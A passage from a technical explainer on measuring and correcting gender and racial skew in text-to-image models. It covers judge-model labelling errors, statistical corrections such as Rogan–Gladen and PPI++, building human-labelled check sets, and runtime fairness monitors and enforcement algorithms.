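| no question | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.59 |
| black image and no question | 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.99 |
| unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| unrelated picture | 0.52 | 0.16 to 0.97 |

For a black image, GPT-4.1 mini's scores fell the least and Gemini 3 Pro's fell the most. The other four changes, such as harmless alterations to the picture, shouldn't affect the score, and most judges' scores stayed fairly stable under them.

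Letting judges decline to answer didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases, but in the rest it still barely lowered its scores when something was missing. Telling judges to inspect each part of the input separately helped somewhat, raising Qwen3-VL's overall reliability from 0.660 to 0.726.

Scoring an answer is harder than labelling a nurse's gender, so these figures don't give error rates for an audit. But they do suggest an easy check, which is to mix some black images and empty landscapes in with the images of nurses. If the judge answers "female" for any of these added images, it is guessing.

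### Stereotypes that the judge shares

A judge may have learned the same stereotypes as the image model. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) found that CLIP-type models associated "nurse" with men only 1% to 10% of the time. If an auditor asks such a judge for each nurse's gender, it may label some male nurses as women, which makes the skew look worse than it is. The judge may also hide the bias if the auditor only asks whether the pictures look normal or match the prompt, because it may approve 50 pictures of nurses that all show women.

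Judges can also err against the stereotype. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers whose gender was impossible to see. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models they tested almost never mentioned a gender. When forced to choose a gender, all four labelled at least 88% of the hairdressers male. For nurses, the share labelled male ranged from 33% to 58%.

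At those rates, if a judge without an "unclear" option saw the two invented nurses with their backs to the camera, it would label at least one of them male 55% to 82% of the time. Clothing can also affect the judge. In one of the models, the internal representation's association with women was more than twice as strong for pink scrubs as for blue scrubs.

Labelling errors can also hide a racial skew. *EquiSteer* (2026), which describes a method for diversifying generated people, compared CLIP's labels with GPT-4o's. Of the people GPT-4o labelled white, CLIP gave the same label to only 26% in images from Stable Diffusion XL and 5% in images from SANA 1.5. It labelled many of the others Latino or Asian, so the mostly white images looked more varied than they were. For Stable Diffusion XL, the average distance from equal shares was 0.145 with CLIP's labels and 0.243 with GPT-4o's. The method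 also looked less effective with CLIP's labels, reducing this distance by 35% instead of 65%.

### False exceptions to a guaranteed bias

One exception is enough to disprove a guaranteed bias, so even a very accurate judge can give the wrong result. Suppose all 50 nurses are women and the judge misreads 2% of women as men. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false exception is

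$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

More images make this worse:

| Women misread as men | At least one false exception in 50 images | In 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

The remedy is to have people check every apparent exception. If the bias is real, there are few exceptions, so this takes little time. Checking only these images would miss men whom the judge labelled as women, so people should also check a random sample of the others.

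Suppose the judge labels 8 of 500 nurses as male, and people find that all 8 are women. They then check 100 of the other 492 images and find no men. Because they checked only 100, up to 3.0% of the 492, or about 14 images, could still show men. If the claim is important, people should check all 500.

The auditor can also include missed exceptions in the upper bound. Let $e$ be the true share of men and $s$ the share of men whom the judge recognises. Each image then has a probability of $e \cdot s$ of being an exception that the judge flags and a person confirms. If $n$ images contain no confirmed exception, the 95% upper bound becomes

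$$e_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

For 50 images, this raises the bound from 5.8% to 6.1% if the judge recognises 95% of men, and to 29% if it recognises one in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about one in five failures in conversations with automated transaction agents. It concludes that a 0% failure rate from such a judge can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data.

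### Correcting the share for typical bias

For typical bias, the auditor doesn't need to find every error, because known error rates are enough to correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of men and $p$ the share that the judge labels male. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of men whom it labels male, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of women whom it labels male. The observed share combines the men it recognises and the women it misreads:

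$$p = \theta \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the judge labels 12% of the nurses male, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a true-positive rate of 95%. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 0.10/0.93, or about 10.8%.

The correction can raise or lower the judge's count of men. With these error rates, the count is right on average only when 28.6% of the people are men. When the share of men is lower than that, the judge misreads more women as men than men as women, so its count is too high, and when the share is higher, its count is too low.

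In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied the same correction to generated images under the name CLEAM. They had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared these labels with those from automatic classifiers.

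Human labelers classified 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy put the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. The correction raised this estimate to 63.8%, which reduced the error to 0.62%. For a classifier with 86% accuracy, the correction raised the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%.

Teo and colleagues pointed out that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements smaller than these measurement errors. The models are now old, but the problem remains. The study covered only attributes with two values, and its confidence intervals treated the classifier's error rates as exactly known. Later work addresses both limits.

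### How uncertain the corrected share is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in the error rates. If $n$ is the number of images that the judge labels, and people have labelled $m_1$ men and $m_0$ women to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

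The first term comes from the limited number of images and the other two from the limited number of human labels. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the 10.8% of men, with 100 men and 100 women in the human-labelled set, the margins are:

| Images labelled by the judge | Margin if the error rates were exact | Margin with uncertain error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.7 points | ±10.0 points |
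| 500 | ±3.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 points | ±2.8 points |

The judge's errors add little to the uncertainty with 50 images but account for most of it with 5,000, when generating more images hardly reduces it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples, which changes the interval for 500 images from 6.7–14.8% to 5.6–14.6%.

The correction can give impossible results when the human-labelled set is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations with only three labels for one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

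Using human labels alone is sometimes better than correcting a judge's counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of human labels, either to measure the judge's errors or to estimate a group's share directly. By their formula, if a judge is right for 95% of men and 95% of women, the corrected count is more precise than the direct estimate only when the true share is between about 6% and 94%. This assumes a large human-labelled set and an unlimited supply of images for the judge. The nurse prompt, with about 94% women, is at the edge of that range, so for heavily skewed prompts an auditor may do just as well with human labels alone.

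### When the correction breaks

The correction still works if the share of men changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It fails when those rates change, which can happen if the judge mislabels some groups more often than others. Suppose it labels 1% of young women as men but 10% of old women. If a tenth of the women in the human-labelled set are old, the overall false-positive rate is 1.9%. If half the women drawn by a new image model are old, the actual rate rises to 5.5%. When 10% of that model's nurses are men, the judge labels 14.5% as men, and the outdated correction lowers this only to 13.5%. Switching from photographs to drawings could also change the error rates.

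Comparisons between models are especially risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking the first model's answers, with a difference of only 0.09 between TPR and FPR, compared with 0.38 for the second. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, any mistake in the error rates is magnified.

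Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{check}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of men that people found in the human-labelled set, $p_{\text{check}}$ is the judge's estimate of that share for the same images, and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its estimate for all the other images. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 for a poor judge, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

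Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the older Rogan–Gladen formula because methods like PPI++ require a human-labelled set with the same share of men as the audit. If half the people in that set were men, the judge would label 48.5% of the set male, so PPI++ with $\lambda = 1$ would add 1.5 points to every count. The 12% in the example would become 13.5%, although the true share is 10.8%. PPI++ therefore suits a random sample of the audited images, while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits a deliberately balanced set.

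For more than two values, the error rates form a table of how often the judge gives each label to each true value. The auditor then solves one equation per value. This requires enough human labels for every value, which are hard to get for rare groups.

Some studies check instead whether judge errors could explain their results. Wei and colleagues argue that their classifier would have had to misclassify a large proportion of non-White faces as White to produce the racial skew they found. This argument is convincing for large differences but not for small ones. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) recalculated its fairness score using only images to which three classifiers gave the same race label. The score still rose from 0.284 for the original model to 0.695 for the improved one. This supports the reported improvement,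 but all three classifiers could share an error, and the images they agree on may be the most stereotypical.

### Building a human-labelled check set

A check set is a collection of images that both people and the judge have labelled. An auditor can build one as follows:

1. **Choose the size.** Aim for at least 100 images of each value for every image model. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 100 women, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.0%.
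2. **Find enough rare cases.** A random 100 nurses would include only about six men. The auditor can add men by prompting for "a photo of a male nurse", much as *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* did with prompts for groups of one race and gender. People still have to confirm the labels, and the added men may be easier to recognise than those drawn for the neutral prompt. Another option is to check more of the images that the judge labelled male, but the auditor then has to weight the results to undo the uneven selection.
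3. **Decide on the balance.** Equal numbers are a sensible start, but they aren't always the most efficient. With the error rates in the example and 12% observed men, the rule from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives about 4.6 women for every man, or 165 women and 35 men in a set of 200. Most of the nurses are women, so the false-positive rate has more influence on the result.
4. **Have two people label every image separately.** Give them the same options as the judge, including "unclear", and don't show them its labels. The form used for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper admits pulls people towards it.
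5. **Report disagreements.** A third person can settle them, but the original labels matter too. In the 600 images that two people labelled for *EquiSteer*, they agreed almost perfectly on gender but on only about 80% of the race labels. GPT-4o matched one annotator on 95% of the race labels and the other on 83% to 86%, so its apparent error rate depends on whose labels count as correct. In such cases, the auditor should calculate the correction with each person's labels and publish both results.
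6. **Calculate and publish the error rates.** Give TPR and FPR with confidence intervals for each image model, along with the raw and corrected shares. If the two rates are close together, use the human labels alone.
7. **Repeat the check after any change.** If the judge or its instruction changes, the new version can label the same images, and the human labels remain valid. If the image model or the style of its pictures changes, people have to label new images.

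## Detecting bias in the image stream of a running service

A running service generates images one after another for whatever its users request, and its developer can change the model at any time, whereas an auditor generates images under fixed conditions. The service's operator may want to detect a skew while the service is still generating images, and perhaps correct it. One way is to set rules for how soon each concept group value must appear.

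### Rules about when values appear

The rules apply only to images that pass the filters for subject and readability.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification, Assessment, and Enforcement of Fairness for Generative AIs*, the first version of their paper on conditional fairness, define two rules:

- **Eventual appearance:** every value appears at least once.
- **β-bounded repeated appearance:** every value appears within the first β images, and after each appearance it appears again at most β images later.

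For a group with $n$ values, let $T_k$ be the set of positions in the sequence at which value $k$ appears. The bounded rule requires for every $k$ that

$$T_k \cap \{1, \dots, \beta\} \neq \emptyset \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_k \cap \{t+1, \dots, t+\beta\} \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } t \in T_k$$

where $\cap \dots \neq \emptyset$ means that the two sets share at least one position. The formula printed in the 2024 version sets the repeat deadline one image earlier, but its proof and its definition for finite sequences allow the full β images.

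Every real record ends, so the finite version ignores deadlines that fall after the last image. It also requires the sequence to be longer than β.

Unlike a tally, the bounded rule depends on the order of the images. The 48 readable nurses are 45 women and 3 men. If the men are images 9, 22 and 41, the longest wait for a man is 19 images, so the sequence passes with β = 20. If the men are images 3, 5 and 8 instead, the rule requires another man by image 28, but there are no more men, so the sequence fails.

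The operator also has to decide whose images form the sequence. Cheng and colleagues consider a single conversation. If a service pools images from all its users, the sequence can pass with β = 20 even if one user asked for five nurses and got five women. Keeping a separate sequence for each user would avoid this, but few users request enough nurses for a test.

### What a limit implies about shares

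The bounded rule also limits how unequal the shares can become. Any β consecutive images must contain every value at least once, since otherwise some wait would be longer than β. In the long run, each value therefore has a share of at least 1/β. The $n-1$ less common values together take up at least $(n-1)/\beta$, so the most common value has at most the rest. If the long-run shares exist, the largest possible difference between two of them is

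$$\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{\beta}\right) - \frac{1}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{n}{\beta}$$

With two values, β = 5 allows a difference of 60 points (an 80/20 split), and β = 20 allows 90 points (95/5). A model that repeatedly draws four women and then one man passes with β = 5, although 80% women counts as typical bias at a threshold of 0.8.

Equal shares don't guarantee short waits either. A service that alternates between runs of 50 images of women and 50 of men has an even split but needs β = 51.

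### Testing the rules on independent images

A useful rule should pass a balanced model and fail a skewed one. A rule that only requires a group to appear eventually doesn't do this. Like the test of inherent fairness, it passes even a model that draws a man in one of every million images of nurses. An observer would need about 693,000 of that model's images to have an even chance of seeing a man.

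No finite record can prove that a model breaks this rule, because the missing value might still appear in the next image. In formal verification, such a requirement is called a liveness property. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, contrast it with a safety property, whose violation shows up after a finite time. The bounded rule is a safety property, because it is broken as soon as a deadline is missed.

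However, the bounded rule is too strict for random images. Suppose a model draws men and women independently with equal probability. After each man, the chance that the next five images all show women is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Such a run breaks the rule when β = 5. Any fixed limit has the same problem, because a run long enough to break it will eventually occur by chance.

If a model draws women with probability $p$, the average number of images until β women appear in a row is

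$$\frac{1 - p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}(1-p)}$$

For a balanced model, a run of men breaks the rule just as well, which halves the average to $2^\beta - 1$. The table shows how long different models last on average before they break the rule:

| Limit | Balanced model | 80% women | 94% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 31 images | 10 images | 6 images |
| β = 10 | 1,023 images | 42 images | 14 images |
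| β = 20 | about 1 million images | 429 images | 41 images |

A missed deadline at β = 5 is therefore weak evidence of bias, while one at β = 20 is strong evidence unless the sequence is extremely long. The right limit also depends on the number of values. With four equally likely values, a value takes more than 20 images to reappear about 0.3% of the time, compared with about one time in a million with two.

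### The experiments with ChatGPT and DALL·E 3

Cheng and colleagues tested the rules on ChatGPT with DALL·E 3. They asked for a picture of a poor person, then repeatedly for another one "different from the previous ones", and did the same for a successful business leader. Each sequence had at least 40 images, and they removed images with several people or no recognisable gender.

For business leaders, the smallest β that the sequences satisfied for gender was close to 5. For poor people, it was between 13 and 20, because women appeared much less often. Every ethnic group on the researchers' list, including Native Americans, could recur among the business leaders, but some sequences of poor people lacked a group entirely.

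Independent draws provide a useful comparison. With two values, the smallest sufficient β is one more than the longest run of the same gender. For 40 independent images from a balanced model, the probabilities are:

| Smallest sufficient β | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 4% |
| 5 or less | 26% |
| 6 or less | 54% |
| 13 or more | 0.7% |

The results for poor people would therefore be very unusual for a balanced model. The results for business leaders are slightly more regular than independent draws would typically be, perhaps because each prompt asked for something different. But a β of 5 is compatible with 80% men, so we can't conclude from it that the shares were equal.

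The paper doesn't report the number of sequences, and one conversation can't show what separate users would get. OpenAI has also replaced DALL·E 3 several times since then, so the experiments aren't evidence about current services.

### Monitoring shares instead of waits

Other researchers in runtime verification estimate shares directly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a system's decisions as coin tosses. For images of nurses, heads could mean that the image shows a woman. The paper's simplest monitor stores the running share of heads and adds a margin of error.

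There are two versions of the margin. If $t$ is the number of images so far and $\delta$ is the accepted error probability, they are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{point}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}} \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{uniform}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\big(2\ln(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}) + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{t}}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.05, the pointwise interval contains the true share with at least 95% probability at any one time chosen in advance. Over an unlimited number of checks, it will almost certainly miss the true share at least once. The uniform interval contains the true share at all times simultaneously with at least 95% probability, so it suits an operator who watches a dashboard and acts as soon as something looks wrong.

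| Images | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | ±20 points | ±40 points |
| 500 | ±6 points | ±13 points |
| 5,000 | ±2 points | ±4 points |

If the observed share of women stays at 94%, the pointwise interval lies above 80% after about 95 images and the uniform interval after about 440. Both margins are wider than the exact binomial margins for a single test because the formulas must be valid for any true share.

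Frequency monitors are better than bounded waits at detecting moderate skews. Suppose a model draws 80% women and the observed share is also 80%. The uniform interval excludes an equal split after about 90 images, whereas the model takes 429 images on average to break the bounded-wait rule with β = 20.

A sudden change can take many images to show up in the overall share. Suppose a service has generated 10,000 images of nurses, split evenly between women and men, when an update makes it generate only women. After another 500 images, the overall share of women is still only 52.4%, but the service violates the bounded rule with β = 20 within 20 images of the update.

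A frequency monitor can react faster if it uses only recent images. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) and *FairMon* (2026) use RTLola, a language for specifying calculations on a stream of data. In FairMon, users can choose a sliding window, such as the last 60 seconds, and calculate conditional probabilities, such as the share of women among images of nurses. They can also set a prior, which makes early estimates more stable. For example, three women in the first three images would give a share of 100%, but a prior equivalent to five women and five men would make it 8/13, or 62%.

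The simple margins assume that the probability of drawing a woman never changes. Cano and colleagues use an example with two coins to show how this assumption can mislead. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the process rarely switches coins, a simple monitor will report a bias with high confidence, although heads and tails are equally common in the long run. A service could behave like this if it switched between two model versions every few weeks.

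One remedy is to assume an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect. In the simplest case, a mixing time of $\tau$ makes the pointwise margin $3\sqrt{\tau}$ times as wide. With $\tau = 10$, the monitor needs 90 times as many images to get the same precision.

The calculations take little time. Updating an estimate took less than a millisecond in tests on bank loans and college admissions in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025). For images, labelling takes nearly all the time.

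Running a monitor also doesn't require knowing how the system works, so Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Runtime monitoring of dynamic fairness properties* that trusted third parties could run such monitors as fairness watchdogs. For an image service, a third party would still need access to users' images and prompts, which raises privacy problems.

### Enforcing a limit

Cheng and colleagues also propose an algorithm that keeps a service within its limits while changing as few prompts as possible. Each value has a counter for the number of images left until it is due:

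1. All counters start at β.
2. If the prompt judge finds that a prompt is unrelated to the chosen subject or already fixes a value, the service generates the image normally and leaves the counters alone.
3. For any other prompt, the algorithm looks for $k$ values whose counters all equal $k$, starting with the largest $k$. If it finds them, those values have to fill the next $k$ images, so it picks one at random and adds it to the prompt.
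4. The service generates the image and the image judge labels it. The counter for the value shown returns to β, and the others fall by 1.

The paper's example uses four ethnic groups and β = 50, with a model that draws only Asian people by default:

| After image | Asian | Caucasian | African American | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 47: Asian, like all before it | 50 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
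| 48: Caucasian, added to the prompt | 49 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 49: Latino, added to the prompt | 48 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 50: African American, added to the prompt | 47 | 48 | 50 | 49 |

After 47 images, three values must still appear in the next three, so the algorithm has to intervene. It changes only 3 of the 50 prompts, and every group appears in time.

However, 47 of the 50 people (94%) are Asian, and the same shares recur in every block of 50 images if the model's default doesn't change. The largest and smallest shares differ by 92 points, which is the maximum of 1 − 4/50, so the service has a strong typical bias even though it satisfies its fairness rule.

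To keep the largest share at or below $x$, the operator needs

$$\beta \le \frac{n-1}{1-x}$$

For four values and a maximum share of 50%, β can be at most 6. At that limit, the algorithm would have to change half the prompts if the model always drew the same group by default. A looser limit requires fewer changes only because it allows a larger skew.

### When the values have different limits

In the 2024 algorithm, every value has the same limit. The revised version allows a separate limit for each value but keeps the test for equal counters, which can make it miss a deadline.

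Suppose four values have limits of 50, 10, 11 and 11, and the model always draws value 1 by default. After nine images, the counters are 50, 1, 2 and 2. Value 2 is due in the next image, but values 3 and 4 both have a counter of 2. The algorithm checks larger groups first, so it finds this pair and adds value 3 or 4 to the prompt. Value 2 then misses its deadline at image 10.

Choosing value 2 for image 10 wouldn't solve the problem, because values 3 and 4 would then both be due at image 11. The algorithm has to intervene one image earlier, when the counters are 50, 2, 3 and 3. It doesn't, because no three counters equal 3 and no two equal 2.

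The repair requires two changes. The algorithm should intervene when at least $k$ values have counters of $k$ or less, for any $k$ from 1 to $n$. It should then choose the value with the smallest counter, picking at random only if there is a tie. In the example, this works as follows:

| Next image | Counters before it | Printed rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50, 2, 3, 3 | no change, so value 1 | value 2 |
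| 10 | 50, 1, 2, 2 (printed) or 49, 10, 2, 2 (repaired) | value 3 or 4, so value 2 is late | value 3 or 4 |
| 11 | depends on the previous choice | too late to repair | the other of values 3 and 4 |

The repaired rule meets every deadline if each limit is at least $n$ and the model draws the values it is told to. To see why, suppose that before some image, at most $k$ values are due within the next $k$ images, for every $k$. This condition holds before the first image because no limit is below $n$.

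If, for every $k$, fewer than $k$ values are due, the service can show any value and the condition will still hold for the next image. If exactly $k$ values are due for some $k$, showing the most urgent one removes it from the group. Its new deadline is at least $n$ images away, so it can't cause another conflict immediately. The condition therefore holds before every image, so two values are never due at once.

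With a common limit of at least $n$, the original test is enough. Values that haven't appeared yet have equal counters, and values that have appeared all have different counters because only one counter resets at a time.

### What can still go wrong

The paper's correctness claim assumes that both judges are always right. If the prompt judge misclassifies "a photo of a nurse" as specifying a gender, the service will exempt every such prompt. It could then draw only women for them without any counter changing.

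Mistakes by the image judge can hide long gaps between images of men. Suppose it labels 2% of women as men. In a run of 20 women, there is a 33% chance that it labels at least one as a man. That mistake resets the counter for men, so the service takes longer to generate an actual man. With β = 20, a woman labeled as a man at image 15 can delay the next intervention until image 35.

The image model also has to draw the value that the service adds. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, tested this with HiDream-O1-Image and used GPT-5.5 to label the images. The labels matched the requested gender, age group and ethnicity in 97.4% of 1,000 headshots of medical workers, but they matched the requested mix of people in only 21.9% of three-person group photos.

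A service can check each image before showing it to the user and generate another if the check fails. If each attempt at a headshot succeeds 97.4% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts in a row will fail about once in 57,000 cases. At a success rate of 21.9%, the service needs 13 attempts for at least a 95% chance of one success. Some failures will persist however often the service tries, as when Qwen-Image kept drawing men for "a woman mover".

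### Gentler corrections and filtering

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm does not intervene for a long time and then takes full control. Earlier methods for correcting yes-or-no decisions have similarly abrupt changes. *Fairness Shields* (2024), for example, guarantees fairness in every run over a fixed number of decisions, but only in most runs when the process is repeated over successive periods.

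The energy shields of Cano and colleagues intervene at random, with a probability that rises as the running share moves away from a target. In their setting, the shield can reverse a decision. For images of nurses, an operator might set the probability of replacing a woman with a man to $3(\mu - 0.5)^2$, where $\mu$ is the share of women so far. The probability is then 3% when the share is 60% and 58% when it is 94%.

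If the model draws 94% women and every replacement succeeds, the long-run share $x$ satisfies

$$x = 0.94\,\big(1 - 3(x-0.5)^2\big)$$

which gives about 76%. The correction is smooth, but it doesn't reach 50% because it weakens as the share approaches the target. A steeper function would bring the share closer to 50%.

Another option is to generate extra images and select from them. Jiang and colleagues first draw a random list of the values they need, then generate images until they can fill it. For ten nurses, with men and women equally likely, the list might contain six women and four men. If 6% of the model's nurses are men, finding four takes about 67 images on average. This method leaves the prompt unchanged, so the selected men look like the men the model normally draws.

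Filtering can't supply a value that the model never generates. When Jiang and colleagues prompted HiDream for a headshot of a medical worker without specifying anything else about the person, all 1,000 images showed young women. When the prompt asked for the person's gender, age and ethnicity to be chosen at random, the images still showed only women.

They named one of the 16 combinations in each prompt so that all of them appeared, then filtered the images to correct the remaining imbalance. To get headshots very close to equal shares, they had to generate about three images per returned image with HiDream and Qwen-Image, and about five with Flux. Group photos required about 12 per returned image with HiDream.
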